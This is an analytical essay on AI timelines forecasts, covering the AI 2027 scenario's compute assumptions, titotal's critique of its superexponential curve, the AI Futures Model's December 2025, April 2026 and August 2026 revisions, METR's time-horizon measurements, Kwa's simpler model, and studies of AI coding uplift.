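Dean kept the share of compute for running AI researchers at 6% because additional researchers would have too little compute for their experiments. Readers of Cotra's 2022 update had worried about this bottleneck, and in the scenario the company eases it by moving chips out of training and serving customers. Dean called this part of his forecast a best guess and was more confident about the supply of chips.

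Dean's training figures are all in physical FLOP, so comparing them with earlier requirements means assuming a rate of algorithmic progress. The assumption here is that efficiency triples with each year of human research. Mid-2020 to the start of 2026 is 5.5 years. In the scenario, AI makes software progress 1.5 times faster from early 2026, so 2026 counts as 1.5 years. Dean gives an average speed-up of 4 for the first quarter of 2027, so that quarter counts as one year. Over the total of eight years, efficiency rises about 6,600-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought people alone would most likely need another four years to reach the next milestone, an AI that does all of AI research better than the best human. Those four years would raise efficiency a further 81-fold.

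| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Physical compute | Effective compute, in 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes software progress 1.5 times faster | early 2026 | 4e27 FLOP | about 2e30 FLOP |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 2e28 FLOP | about 1e32 FLOP |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 3e28 FLOP | about 2e34 FLOP |

The last figure is probably too high, because the four-year estimate is based on a fixed number of researchers and chips, and efficiency is unlikely to triple every year without more of either. The growth rate of efficiency matters even more. If it is sixfold a year rather than threefold, the superhuman coder arrives at about 3e34 FLOP.

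These requirements are close to those in Davidson's 2023 model, where 1e32 FLOP was enough for 20% of cognitive tasks and full automation of AI research took between 7e34 and 3e35. AI 2027 puts a superhuman AI researcher at 2e34, less than one order of magnitude below the bottom of that range. Davidson's median for full automation was 2043, so AI 2027 gets its early date mostly from faster growth in effective compute, and a large part of that growth comes from AI speeding up research.

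### The curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. His main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total for n doublings is

time = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

The time needed for n doublings never exceeds 45 months, however large n gets, so an unlimited number of doublings fits in before December 2028, when the horizon becomes infinite. The starting point has little effect on the date. If AI in March 2025 had managed only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, it would need 36 extra doublings to reach Lifland's ten years of work, but it would get there only eight months later.

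Titotal thought Lifland and Jurkovic had given little reason to choose this curve. He showed that two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fit METR's data about equally well, though one gives an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months. He also ran the model backwards from 2025 and found that it did not match past time horizons or the forecasters' own view of how much AI had already helped research. He objected that even the "exponential" case grows faster than exponentially once the research speed-up is added.

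The AI Futures team replied in December 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They agreed that many curves fit the data, and blamed the model's poor match with the past largely on the mistake in the speed-up code. Correcting it made the superexponential curve fit past horizons much better and the exponential curve fit them worse. They admitted that this was partly luck, since they hadn't tested the model on past data before publishing.

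They also said they should have given superexponential growth in the time horizon more than a 45% chance. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so if a finite amount of effective compute is enough to reach that point, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do. Doubling the horizon from one minute to two may take new knowledge, while doubling it from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly takes more of the same skill at planning and correcting mistakes.

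The second argument is the better one. METR's horizon depends on how often the AI succeeds, so an AI could outdo people at every task length and still have a finite horizon if it failed more often on longer tasks. Even if both arguments are right, they only support a curve that eventually bends upwards. They don't show that the curve was already bending in 2025 or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before, and the forecast depended on both.

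Titotal also said that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. The team answered that the alternative is intuition without a model, and that people already rely on some view of AI timelines when they decide, for example, whether to go to law school. This is a fair defence of building a model, but a weaker defence of this particular one, because the team could have simply extended METR's trend, which required guessing far fewer numbers.

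Corrections for problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median for the first method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The largest change, which added 13 months, was a better treatment of diminishing returns in research, borrowed from Davidson's model. By then the team was about to replace the whole model.

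### How reality has compared

The first method makes predictions that METR has since been able to test. The table shows the 80% horizons from the central values, without any research speed-up, next to the measured ones. (METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, so the comparison is approximate.)

| | Exponential | Superexponential | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (GPT-5) | 32 minutes | 33 minutes | 38 minutes |
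| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 82 minutes | 95 minutes | 70 minutes |
| April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 111 minutes | 141 minutes | 186 minutes |

The method has done well so far, though the assumed doubling time of 4.5 months looks slightly too long. The two curves differ by less than METR's margin of error, so the measurements can't yet distinguish them. But the scenario requires much faster growth than either curve. To get from 186 minutes to even Jurkovic's threshold by March 2027, the horizon would have to double about every seven weeks.

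The AI Futures Project estimated that real progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August 2026 it raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive around March 2028, and at 70% to 90%, between May 2027 and January 2028.

Training compute is further behind the scenario. In AI 2027, Agent-0 reaches 1e27 FLOP in May 2025 and Agent-1 reaches 4e27 in February 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used just under 1e27. If the grades are roughly right, AI has kept up most of the scenario's pace with about a quarter of the training compute, which suggests that this much progress didn't require training runs as large as Dean projected.

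## Why did the estimate move later in December 2025 and earlier in April 2026?

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the simulations behind AI 2027 with a single model and moved its forecast for the full automation of coding three to five years later. Most of that change came from correcting how the old model calculated the speed of progress. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their own dates about a year and a half earlier, mostly because of a lower estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder needs.

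### How the model sets the compute requirement

AI 2027's first method projected the trend in METR's time horizons forward by calendar date, which works only while the inputs to AI progress keep growing at the same pace. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that OpenAI's total research compute and the time horizons of its models both grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025, at nearly the same rate. If compute drives the horizon, a slowdown in chip purchases would slow the horizon's growth too.

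The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) therefore relates the horizon to effective compute instead of the date. The calculation has five steps:

1. The model estimates how fast effective compute grows with human researchers alone.
2. It uses that growth to convert METR's trend from months into effective compute.
3. The forecaster chooses the 80% time horizon at which AI could replace a company's human coders.
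4. The model extends the trend to that horizon and reads off the effective compute. This is the compute requirement for the automated coder.
5. It then simulates how soon the leading company gets there, this time with AI helping the researchers.

For example, if effective compute grows tenfold a year and the horizon doubles every four months, each OOM brings three doublings. An AI that needs nine more doublings is three OOMs short of the requirement. The company gains those three OOMs in three years without help from AI, and sooner with it.

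The model uses time horizons only to set the compute requirement. A forecaster could keep the rest of the model and take the requirement from another source, even Cotra's biological anchors.

In the model, an AI counts as an automated coder if, working alone on 5% of the company's compute, it could get as much coding done as the human coders could without AI. Before that point, the share of coding tasks that AI does grows along an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. The team fits this curve to AI's present help with coding and to the requirement for an automated coder. Extra coding labour has diminishing returns, so 100 times as much labour makes coding only about ten times faster. Research also needs compute for experiments, which limits how much it speeds up when coding gets faster.

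### How long a horizon is long enough?

In December, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years of human work, while Lifland thought it would need 125 years. Readers questioned both the figures and the assumption that the horizon would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling easier than the one before.

A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that an AI could be superhuman with a finite horizon. An engineer who works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time on software does ten years of software work, so an AI that could reliably do ten-year tasks would already be beyond any single person.

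Kokotajlo answered with a toy model. Suppose a person's performance after working for a time t is h₀ + h × t, and an AI's is a₀ + a × t. The AI starts ahead because it is fast and knows a lot, but it gains less from extra time. The person catches up at

t = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)

and this is the AI's time horizon. If the AI starts 20 points ahead and the person gains 10 points a day, an AI that gains 8 points a day has a horizon of ten days. At 9 points a day, the horizon is 20 days. At 10 points a day, the person never catches up. So two equal improvements in the AI first double the horizon and then make it infinite.

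The physicist replied that performance flattens out with time, for people and for AI. Kokotajlo said that curved versions of the toy model lead to the same conclusion. He also accepted that a forecaster could reasonably use an exponential trend with a lower threshold, which means nobody can judge the threshold separately from the shape of the curve.

Another reader went further, arguing that the case for a steeper curve is only about how the horizon relates to an AI's abilities, and gives no reason to expect those abilities sooner. Yet in the model, a steeper curve lowers the compute requirement and brings the date forward. The objection seems right. Lifland's very high threshold offsets some of this effect, but the guesses about steepness and threshold may not balance.

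Another objection was that METR's tests mostly give the AI simple, general-purpose tools. An AI with better tools might break a large project into parts it can check one at a time, and so manage with a shorter horizon. Lifland agreed that this could justify a somewhat lower threshold, but he hadn't accounted for it.

In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that changing only the parameter for how much easier each doubling gets can move the estimated arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. With Kokotajlo's settings, the estimate was 2029 under a superexponential trend and 2034 under an exponential one. Shortening the doubling time to about four months moved the exponential estimate to 2030.

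### Why the December forecast was later

To compare the new model with the old one, the team ran both with Lifland's central values and the superhuman coder as the milestone. The old model gave January 2027 with a superexponential trend and September 2028 with an exponential one. The new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the larger gap, of about five years, roughly as follows:

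| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| The leading company's compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Software progress also depends on compute for experiments | 1 year |
| Updated parameters, mostly for the time horizon trend | 1 year |

The first row includes two corrections. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency grew twice as fast permanently. The new model accounts for ideas getting harder to find, as Davidson's did in 2023. The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder milestone. About half of that excess came from the coding mistake that critics had pointed out earlier in 2025, and the rest came from a more optimistic assumption about how AI's help would grow between the present and the milestone.

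Most of the five-year delay came from a correction to the forecasters' view of how research speeds up and from lower projections for the inputs to research, so it was not a sign that AI had disappointed in 2025. Only about 0.6 years came directly from observing AI progress, because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the team had predicted. Even that figure leaves out the strong 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's newest large model at the time.

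The model conflicted with Kokotajlo's intuition, which still put the automated coder no more than five years away. He mostly deferred to the model and kept its median for his overall forecast. But he widened the range, giving a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

### What the newspapers compared

Several newspapers reported the new model as a delay from 2027 to the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project corrected these reports in January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The articles had compared the single most likely year in the old forecast with a median-style date from the new one. They had also presented the website's default date as Kokotajlo's view, although it was based on Lifland's settings. When a reader described a shift from 2027 to 2031, Kokotajlo replied on the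 project's blog that for him it was "more like from 2027 to 2029".

The correction gives both forecasters' medians for AGI, by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

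Most of the shift in each median came before the team published the new model. Lifland moved his to 2033 after corrections to the old model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, then to 2035 based on the new model's early results. Kokotajlo said his median was 2030 because events were running somewhat behind the scenario.

Lifland's own forecast put the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model did, and AGI about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model made the later stages too slow because it left out AI's help with chip design, chip manufacturing and the wider economy.

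### From coding to the rest of research

An automated coder doesn't automate all of AI research, since people may still choose the experiments. The model represents this remaining work with "research taste", the value a researcher gets from each experiment. It assigns a taste of 1 to the median researcher at an AI company and 3.7 to one at the 99.9th percentile. In the model, AI's taste rises with effective compute, and the company replaces each researcher whose taste the AI surpasses.

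Full automation of AI research therefore needs more effective compute than the automated coder, and how much more depends on how fast AI's research taste improves. The team had no direct measurements of that rate, so it assumed that AI would move through the human range of research taste about as quickly as it had in other skills.

This part of the model also now predicts slower acceleration than AI 2027 did. In AI 2027, once AI had taken over research, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 70% as long as the previous one. With the new central values, each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last if better taste were the only source of progress. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling still takes less time than the last. Growth in compute adds to progress in every case, so the slower simulations don't imply that research stalls.

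### What changed by April

Three months after publishing the model, the AI Futures Project moved the medians for the automated coder in the other direction:

| | December 2025 model and January forecasts | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 |

Their medians for AGI also moved earlier by about a year and a half. The team gave four reasons, beginning with a new version of METR's test.

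METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, having increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, removed or repaired faulty tasks, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower early estimates and higher recent ones make the trend steeper, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

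The fall from 109 to 89 days came from the new measurements, since no AI had improved between the two calculations. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The old tasks weren't necessarily wrong, but a trend that changes by about a fifth when the tasks change is a rough guide to events several years away.

The second reason was that new models, namely Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, stayed on the fast trend that had begun in 2024. This is better evidence than the change of test, because it contradicted a prediction Kokotajlo had made. In December he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, because he expected that companies would soon be unable to keep increasing reinforcement learning so quickly.

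The third reason, which followed from the first two, was that both forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time. Both had put it at 5.5 months. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, still well above the 89 days of METR's trend since 2024. Their figures are closer to the trend since 2023, which *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* gives as about 129 days.

Finally, Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was a judgement about how to interpret the measurements. A forecaster who lowers the threshold because a model is impressive risks double-counting if they also treat that model's long horizon as separate evidence.

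### The April revision in doublings and compute

A year of human work is about 2,000 hours. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so reaching 2,000 takes 7.4 doublings, or about 30 months at four months each. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, the rate Scott Alexander uses, those 30 months add 2.5 OOMs. Raising the threshold from one year to three adds 1.6 doublings, or another six months and about half an OOM.

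However, the calculation makes the threshold look too close because it starts from a 50% horizon and ends at an 80% one. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is only 70 minutes. One year of work is almost 11 doublings from there, which takes 43 months and 3.7 OOMs.

The table shows the results of this corrected calculation under the old and new settings. The calculation starts from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and assumes exponential growth with no extra help from AI.

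| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | October 2031 (5.8 OOMs) | March 2030 (4.2 OOMs) |
| One year | January 2031 (5.1 OOMs) | September 2029 (3.7 OOMs) |

The shorter doubling time alone brings the date forward by about 19 months, the lower threshold alone by about nine, and the two together by 25. Kokotajlo's actual dates are earlier than this calculation gives because his model includes superexponential growth and AI's help with research. Lifland's revision also supports attributing most of the change to the doubling time, since his date moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's even though the team reported no cut in his threshold.

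In this model, a shorter doubling time lowers the compute requirement. Growth in effective compute comes from separate estimates of chips and software, so if the horizon doubles faster while that growth stays the same, each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute brings more doublings. The distance from Opus 4.6 to the automated coder falls from 5.8 OOMs to 3.7. December's corrections, by contrast, had mostly changed how fast a company approaches the requirement.

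The size of the fall depends on how the forecaster counts effective compute. In the model, GPT-5 is about four OOMs above GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier. That is nearly 1.7 OOMs a year, while Alexander's rate is one. At the higher rate, the same dates imply a fall from about nine OOMs to six. A forecaster can therefore change the stated requirement by several OOMs without changing the date.

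The team also mentioned evidence from outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and some researchers at AI companies still expected automated research sooner than the team did. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave these predictions only a little weight.

### How far do the measurements reach?

A one-year threshold is far outside the range of METR's tasks. On its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A year of work is seven doublings beyond 16 hours, and nobody can yet check whether the trend continues that far.

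METR added the warning on May 8, 2026, when it also added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker. That was still the newest model listed at the start of September. METR notes on the tracker that it doesn't measure every important release, so there may be a model with a longer horizon than any listed there. METR (2026) had already described the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated in its progress report for February.

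The uncertainty was large even well below that limit. Under the first version of the test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A forecast that starts at the top of that interval needs about 3.5 fewer doublings than one that starts at the bottom. At four months per doubling, the two forecasts differ by 14 months even if all their other assumptions are the same.

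METR explains that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. METR fits one curve with two parameters to all of a model's results, so a model that gets better at the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The shortage of long tasks therefore also affects the 80% horizon, which Kokotajlo and Lifland use, even though it is shorter than the 50% horizon.

METR also has measured human times for only a few of the longest tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. If those estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Errors in individual task times matter less for the long-run trend, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

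It is also unclear what a horizon of several years would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, while people who work on a project for three years talk to colleagues and get feedback from a manager. An AI with a three-year horizon might need the same feedback or be able to do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks that could distinguish these two cases. This seems a more basic problem than the error bars, since better measurements of short tasks wouldn't solve it.

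### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa, the lead researcher on the original horizon study, tried to forecast automation without using horizons. His model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It appeared in February 2026 as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has three equations:

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

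yearly change in S = R × S^(1 − β)

- C is physical compute and S is software efficiency, so C × S is effective compute.
- f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.
- E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of them.
- σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.
- v determines how quickly more effective compute leads to more automation.
- L is the number of human researchers, and R is the amount of research.
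- α and ζ determine how much researchers and compute contribute to research.
- β determines how much harder further software improvements become.

As in Davidson's model, people concentrate on the tasks that AI can't yet do, so the second equation divides L by 1 − f. The resulting software improvements raise f again.

Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and he put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. With these values, the first equation gives how many more OOMs of effective compute are needed to reach each level of automation. The table shows the results for a starting share of 37.5%.

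| Share of AI research automated | Fast automation (1/v = 1.5) | Middle (1/v = 2.85) | Slow automation (1/v = 4.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 99% | 3.3 | 6.3 | 9.3 |

In the middle column, going from 90% to 99% automation takes about three OOMs, nearly as much as reaching 90%. Kwa assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and physical compute 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together. At that constant rate, the 6.3 OOMs needed for 99% would take until autumn 2031. His median for 99% is a little later, in 2032, because he expected compute growth to slow after 2029 and software to become harder to improve.

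In this model, AI speeds up research surprisingly little. At 99% automation, people can put 100 times as much effort into each remaining task, but research becomes only about 2.7 times faster if α is about 0.21, the middle of Kwa's range. Most of the growth in research comes from more compute.

Kwa chose several conservative assumptions. In his model, AI never fully automates the work, software doesn't improve superexponentially through longer horizons, and abundant AI labour can't make up for the tasks that only people can do. One simplification has the opposite effect, since his formula lets more compute keep speeding up research without limit, even if labour stays the same.

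He named two main uncertainties. One is how to measure algorithmic progress, for which the benchmark estimates described earlier ranged from no progress to 50-fold a year. The other is how effective compute relates to the share of real research tasks that AI can do. John Crox had guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research, while Kwa's range for January 2026 starts at 25%. AI improved during those 13 months, but much of the difference probably comes from how automation is defined. Kwa counts half of a researcher's work as automated if AI makes them twice as fast, even if they are still involved in every task.

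The date depends most on v and β. Kwa found that the forecast moves past 2036 only if automation is slow and software improvements also quickly become harder. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or somebody deliberately slowed it. That conclusion seems too confident for a model he built in about 15 hours from educated guesses. The model also borrows much of its structure and its later compute projections from the AI Futures Model, so the two forecasts aren't independent.

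The two forecasts also refer to different milestones. Lifland's mid-2030 is for automating coding alone, while Kwa's 2032 is for automating nearly all of AI research. The simpler model shows that a forecast of the early 2030s doesn't require the horizon to shoot towards infinity. But Kwa couldn't test the model on years before 2025, because AI had automated too little research by then for the effect to be visible.

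## What do studies of AI speed-up show, and how did they enter the August 2026 estimate?

If AI is gradually taking over AI research, researchers should already be working measurably faster. Forecasters use the term "coding uplift" for the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 2 means engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it, and an uplift below 1 means AI slows them down. Estimates of AI's effect on programmers and researchers since 2025 range from 0.84 to 4. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made coding uplift the main basis of its forecast for when the automated coder will arrive, so the choice among these estimates now affects the predicted date.

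### Randomised trials

The most carefully controlled study gave the lowest figure. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

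The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, an uplift of about 0.84. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

This was a hard setting for AI to help in because the programmers knew their code very well, the projects had strict standards, and fewer than half of the participants had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues don't claim that the result holds for other kinds of programming or for later models.

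METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Among those ten, AI cut the time per job by 18%, an uplift of about 1.2. Among the 47 new participants, it cut the time by 4%, an uplift of about 1.04. Both confidence intervals include no effect and a slight slowdown.

METR thinks these figures are too low, because many keen users of AI refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Its time records were also unreliable for programmers who ran several agents at once.

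A rough calculation suggests how much the missing jobs matter. If they make up a fifth of the work, measured by how long it takes without AI, and AI speeds them up tenfold while cutting the time for the rest by 4%, then 100 hours of work takes about 79 hours with AI. The true uplift is then 1.27, instead of the 1.04 for the other jobs alone. For a true uplift of 2, the missing jobs would have to make up more than half of the work. METR thought only a minority of jobs and programmers were missing, so their absence probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the trials and the highest survey results.

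### Surveys and estimates

In Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, respondents report much larger gains from the company's models. According to the AI Futures Project, a September 2025 survey drawn from the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code gave a median speed-up of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

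METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4x and 2x. On one of these questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

The sample wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined the responses of the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

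Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates a different quantity, which he calls serial labour acceleration. It is how much faster everyone at a company would have to work, in meetings as well as at the keyboard, to make up for losing AI. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guesses 1.55x for all technical work at Anthropic and 1.75x for research engineering, with low confidence. The AI Futures Project also cites his private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour.

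### An estimate from lines of code

According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026) converted this into a gain in research with a standard production function from economics:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa put at one half. If code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

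The formula assumes researchers keep dividing their time in the same way. But if coding and other work are poor substitutes, researchers with fast AI coders will move their time to the other work, so coding must become more than eight times as fast, perhaps 23 times, for code output to grow eightfold. If the two are good substitutes, researchers will spend most of their time coding, and a fivefold speed-up in coding is enough. Kwa found the total gain is nearly the same in both cases, between 2.75 and 2.91 times.

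The larger uncertainty is whether a line of code is worth as much as before. In data from METR's first trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per job when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 makes Anthropic's real increase about 4.4 times and lowers Kwa's estimate of the research gain to around 2x. Researchers may also write code they barely need, such as a web page that Kwa's colleagues at METR made to display the dependencies between tasks in a project. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x, and he notes that others at METR disagree with it.

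### Why the estimates differ

| Evidence | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, early 2025 | Speed on jobs chosen in advance | 0.84 |
| Trial, from August 2025 | The same, with many keen users missing | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Anthropic survey, September 2025 | Reported gain among heavy users | 1.25 |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Equivalent working speed, all technical work | 1.55 |
| METR survey, early 2026 | Value of work | 1.4 to 2 |
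| Anthropic's code, mid-2026 | Research output | about 2.5 |
| METR survey, early 2026 | Speed | 3 |
| Anthropic poll, March 2026 | Reported output | 4 |

Some of the spread comes from better models, since more than a year separates the first trial from Anthropic's code figures. But METR's survey gives both 1.4 and 3 for the same people in the same months, so much of the spread must come from differences in what the studies measure.

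Suppose a researcher with AI finishes her usual 40 hours of work in 30. In the remaining 10 hours she builds a data dashboard that would have taken 100 hours by hand but is worth only as much as 14 hours of her usual work. Without AI, the whole week's work would have taken 140 hours, so she can truthfully report a speed-up of 3.5 times. But the value of her work rose from 40 hours' worth to 54, or 1.35 times, and a forecaster needs this smaller number to predict the pace of AI research.

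METR suspects that Anthropic's staff answered the question about speed, although the poll asked them to consider only projects they would have done anyway. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that the same mistake could lead people to report a gain of between 3x and 20x when the true gain is 1.6x.

People also misjudge their own speed. In the first trial, the programmers' estimate was wrong by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just done the work. An error of that size could explain a reported speed-up of 1.25x, but not most of a reported 4x.

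A speed-up between about 1.5x and 2.5x seems best supported, at least for AI companies in mid-2026. The trials are too old and leave out too many of the people who gain most, while Anthropic doesn't fully believe its own figure of 4x. If Greenblatt came to believe that the 4x was real by his definition, his median forecast for the automated coder would move from four years away to 1.3 years away.

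### How the August update sets the requirement

Because the time horizon an automated coder needs was so uncertain, the AI Futures Project had been looking for other methods to estimate the coder's compute requirement. The August 2026 update adds two such methods.

For the uplift method, the forecaster enters the present coding uplift and its growth rate. These two values determine how the share of coding work done by AI rises with effective compute. The model extends that curve to the automated coder to estimate the effective compute needed to reach it.

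The revenue method relates the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster guesses how much revenue the company will have when it first has an automated coder, then uses this relationship to find the ECI at that point. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing power the company uses to serve customers. Because the team expects revenue growth to slow, it uses a current rate of five to seven times a year instead of Anthropic's tenfold growth. At those rates, a tenfold error in the revenue threshold moves the date by 14 to 17 months.

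Each forecaster runs the model with all three methods and combines the results using personal weights. Uplift gets the most weight, for two reasons. First, the team thinks it is clearer what uplift an automated coder would bring than what revenue or time horizon it would need. Second, the date changes little with the choice of uplift threshold. Kokotajlo's target is an uplift of 20x, and using the 32x that the full model gives with its central settings delays the date by only three or four months. By contrast, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's time-horizon thresholds in December were more than five doublings apart.

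The other reason is that uplift seems to grow more like a steady exponential than time horizons do, so the estimate depends less on the assumed shape of the curve. But uplift is much harder to measure than a time horizon, so although the method no longer needs an uncertain threshold, its starting point is uncertain.

### The calculation with Kokotajlo's values

The update also includes a simple version with three inputs, which gives similar dates to the full model. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. One is the right number to subtract because an uplift of 1 means that AI contributes nothing. The time to the automated coder is

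months = D × log₂((target − 1) / (present − 1))

where D is the number of months in which uplift minus one doubles.

Kokotajlo's median values are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and a target of 20x. Uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The uplift would be 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after 15 and 17x after 20, reaching 20x around May 2028. If the present uplift is only 1.2x, the top of the range in METR's second trial, uplift minus one starts at 0.2 and reaching 20x would take 33 months.

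| Present uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 months | 44 months | 62 months |
| 1.2x | 23 months | 33 months | 46 months |
| 2x | 15 months | 21 months | 30 months |
| 4x | 9 months | 13 months | 19 months |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound and chose 2x after weighing Anthropic's poll, Greenblatt's estimate and other evidence. The choice also depends on whether the figure covers only coding or all of a researcher's work. Kwa's 2.5x covers all of it. If half of that work is coding and AI helps with nothing else, coding must have become about six times as productive to produce a 2.5x overall gain. Starting the calculation from 6x leaves only about nine months.

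The doubling time has weaker support. Between Anthropic's two surveys, uplift minus one grew from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-run trend in capability. It also argues that exaggeration by staff wouldn't affect the growth rate much unless the exaggeration was increasing quickly.

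The gap between the speed-up people report and the value they add may well have been growing, because the more AI can do, the more time people spend on low-value work that would have been slow by hand. The surveys also covered different groups of staff. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the speed-up was growing more slowly than the surveys implied. Greenblatt's published guesses fit this choice. He put the engineering speed-up at 1.4x at the start of 2026 and 1.6x three months later, so the gain above 1x was doubling about every five months.

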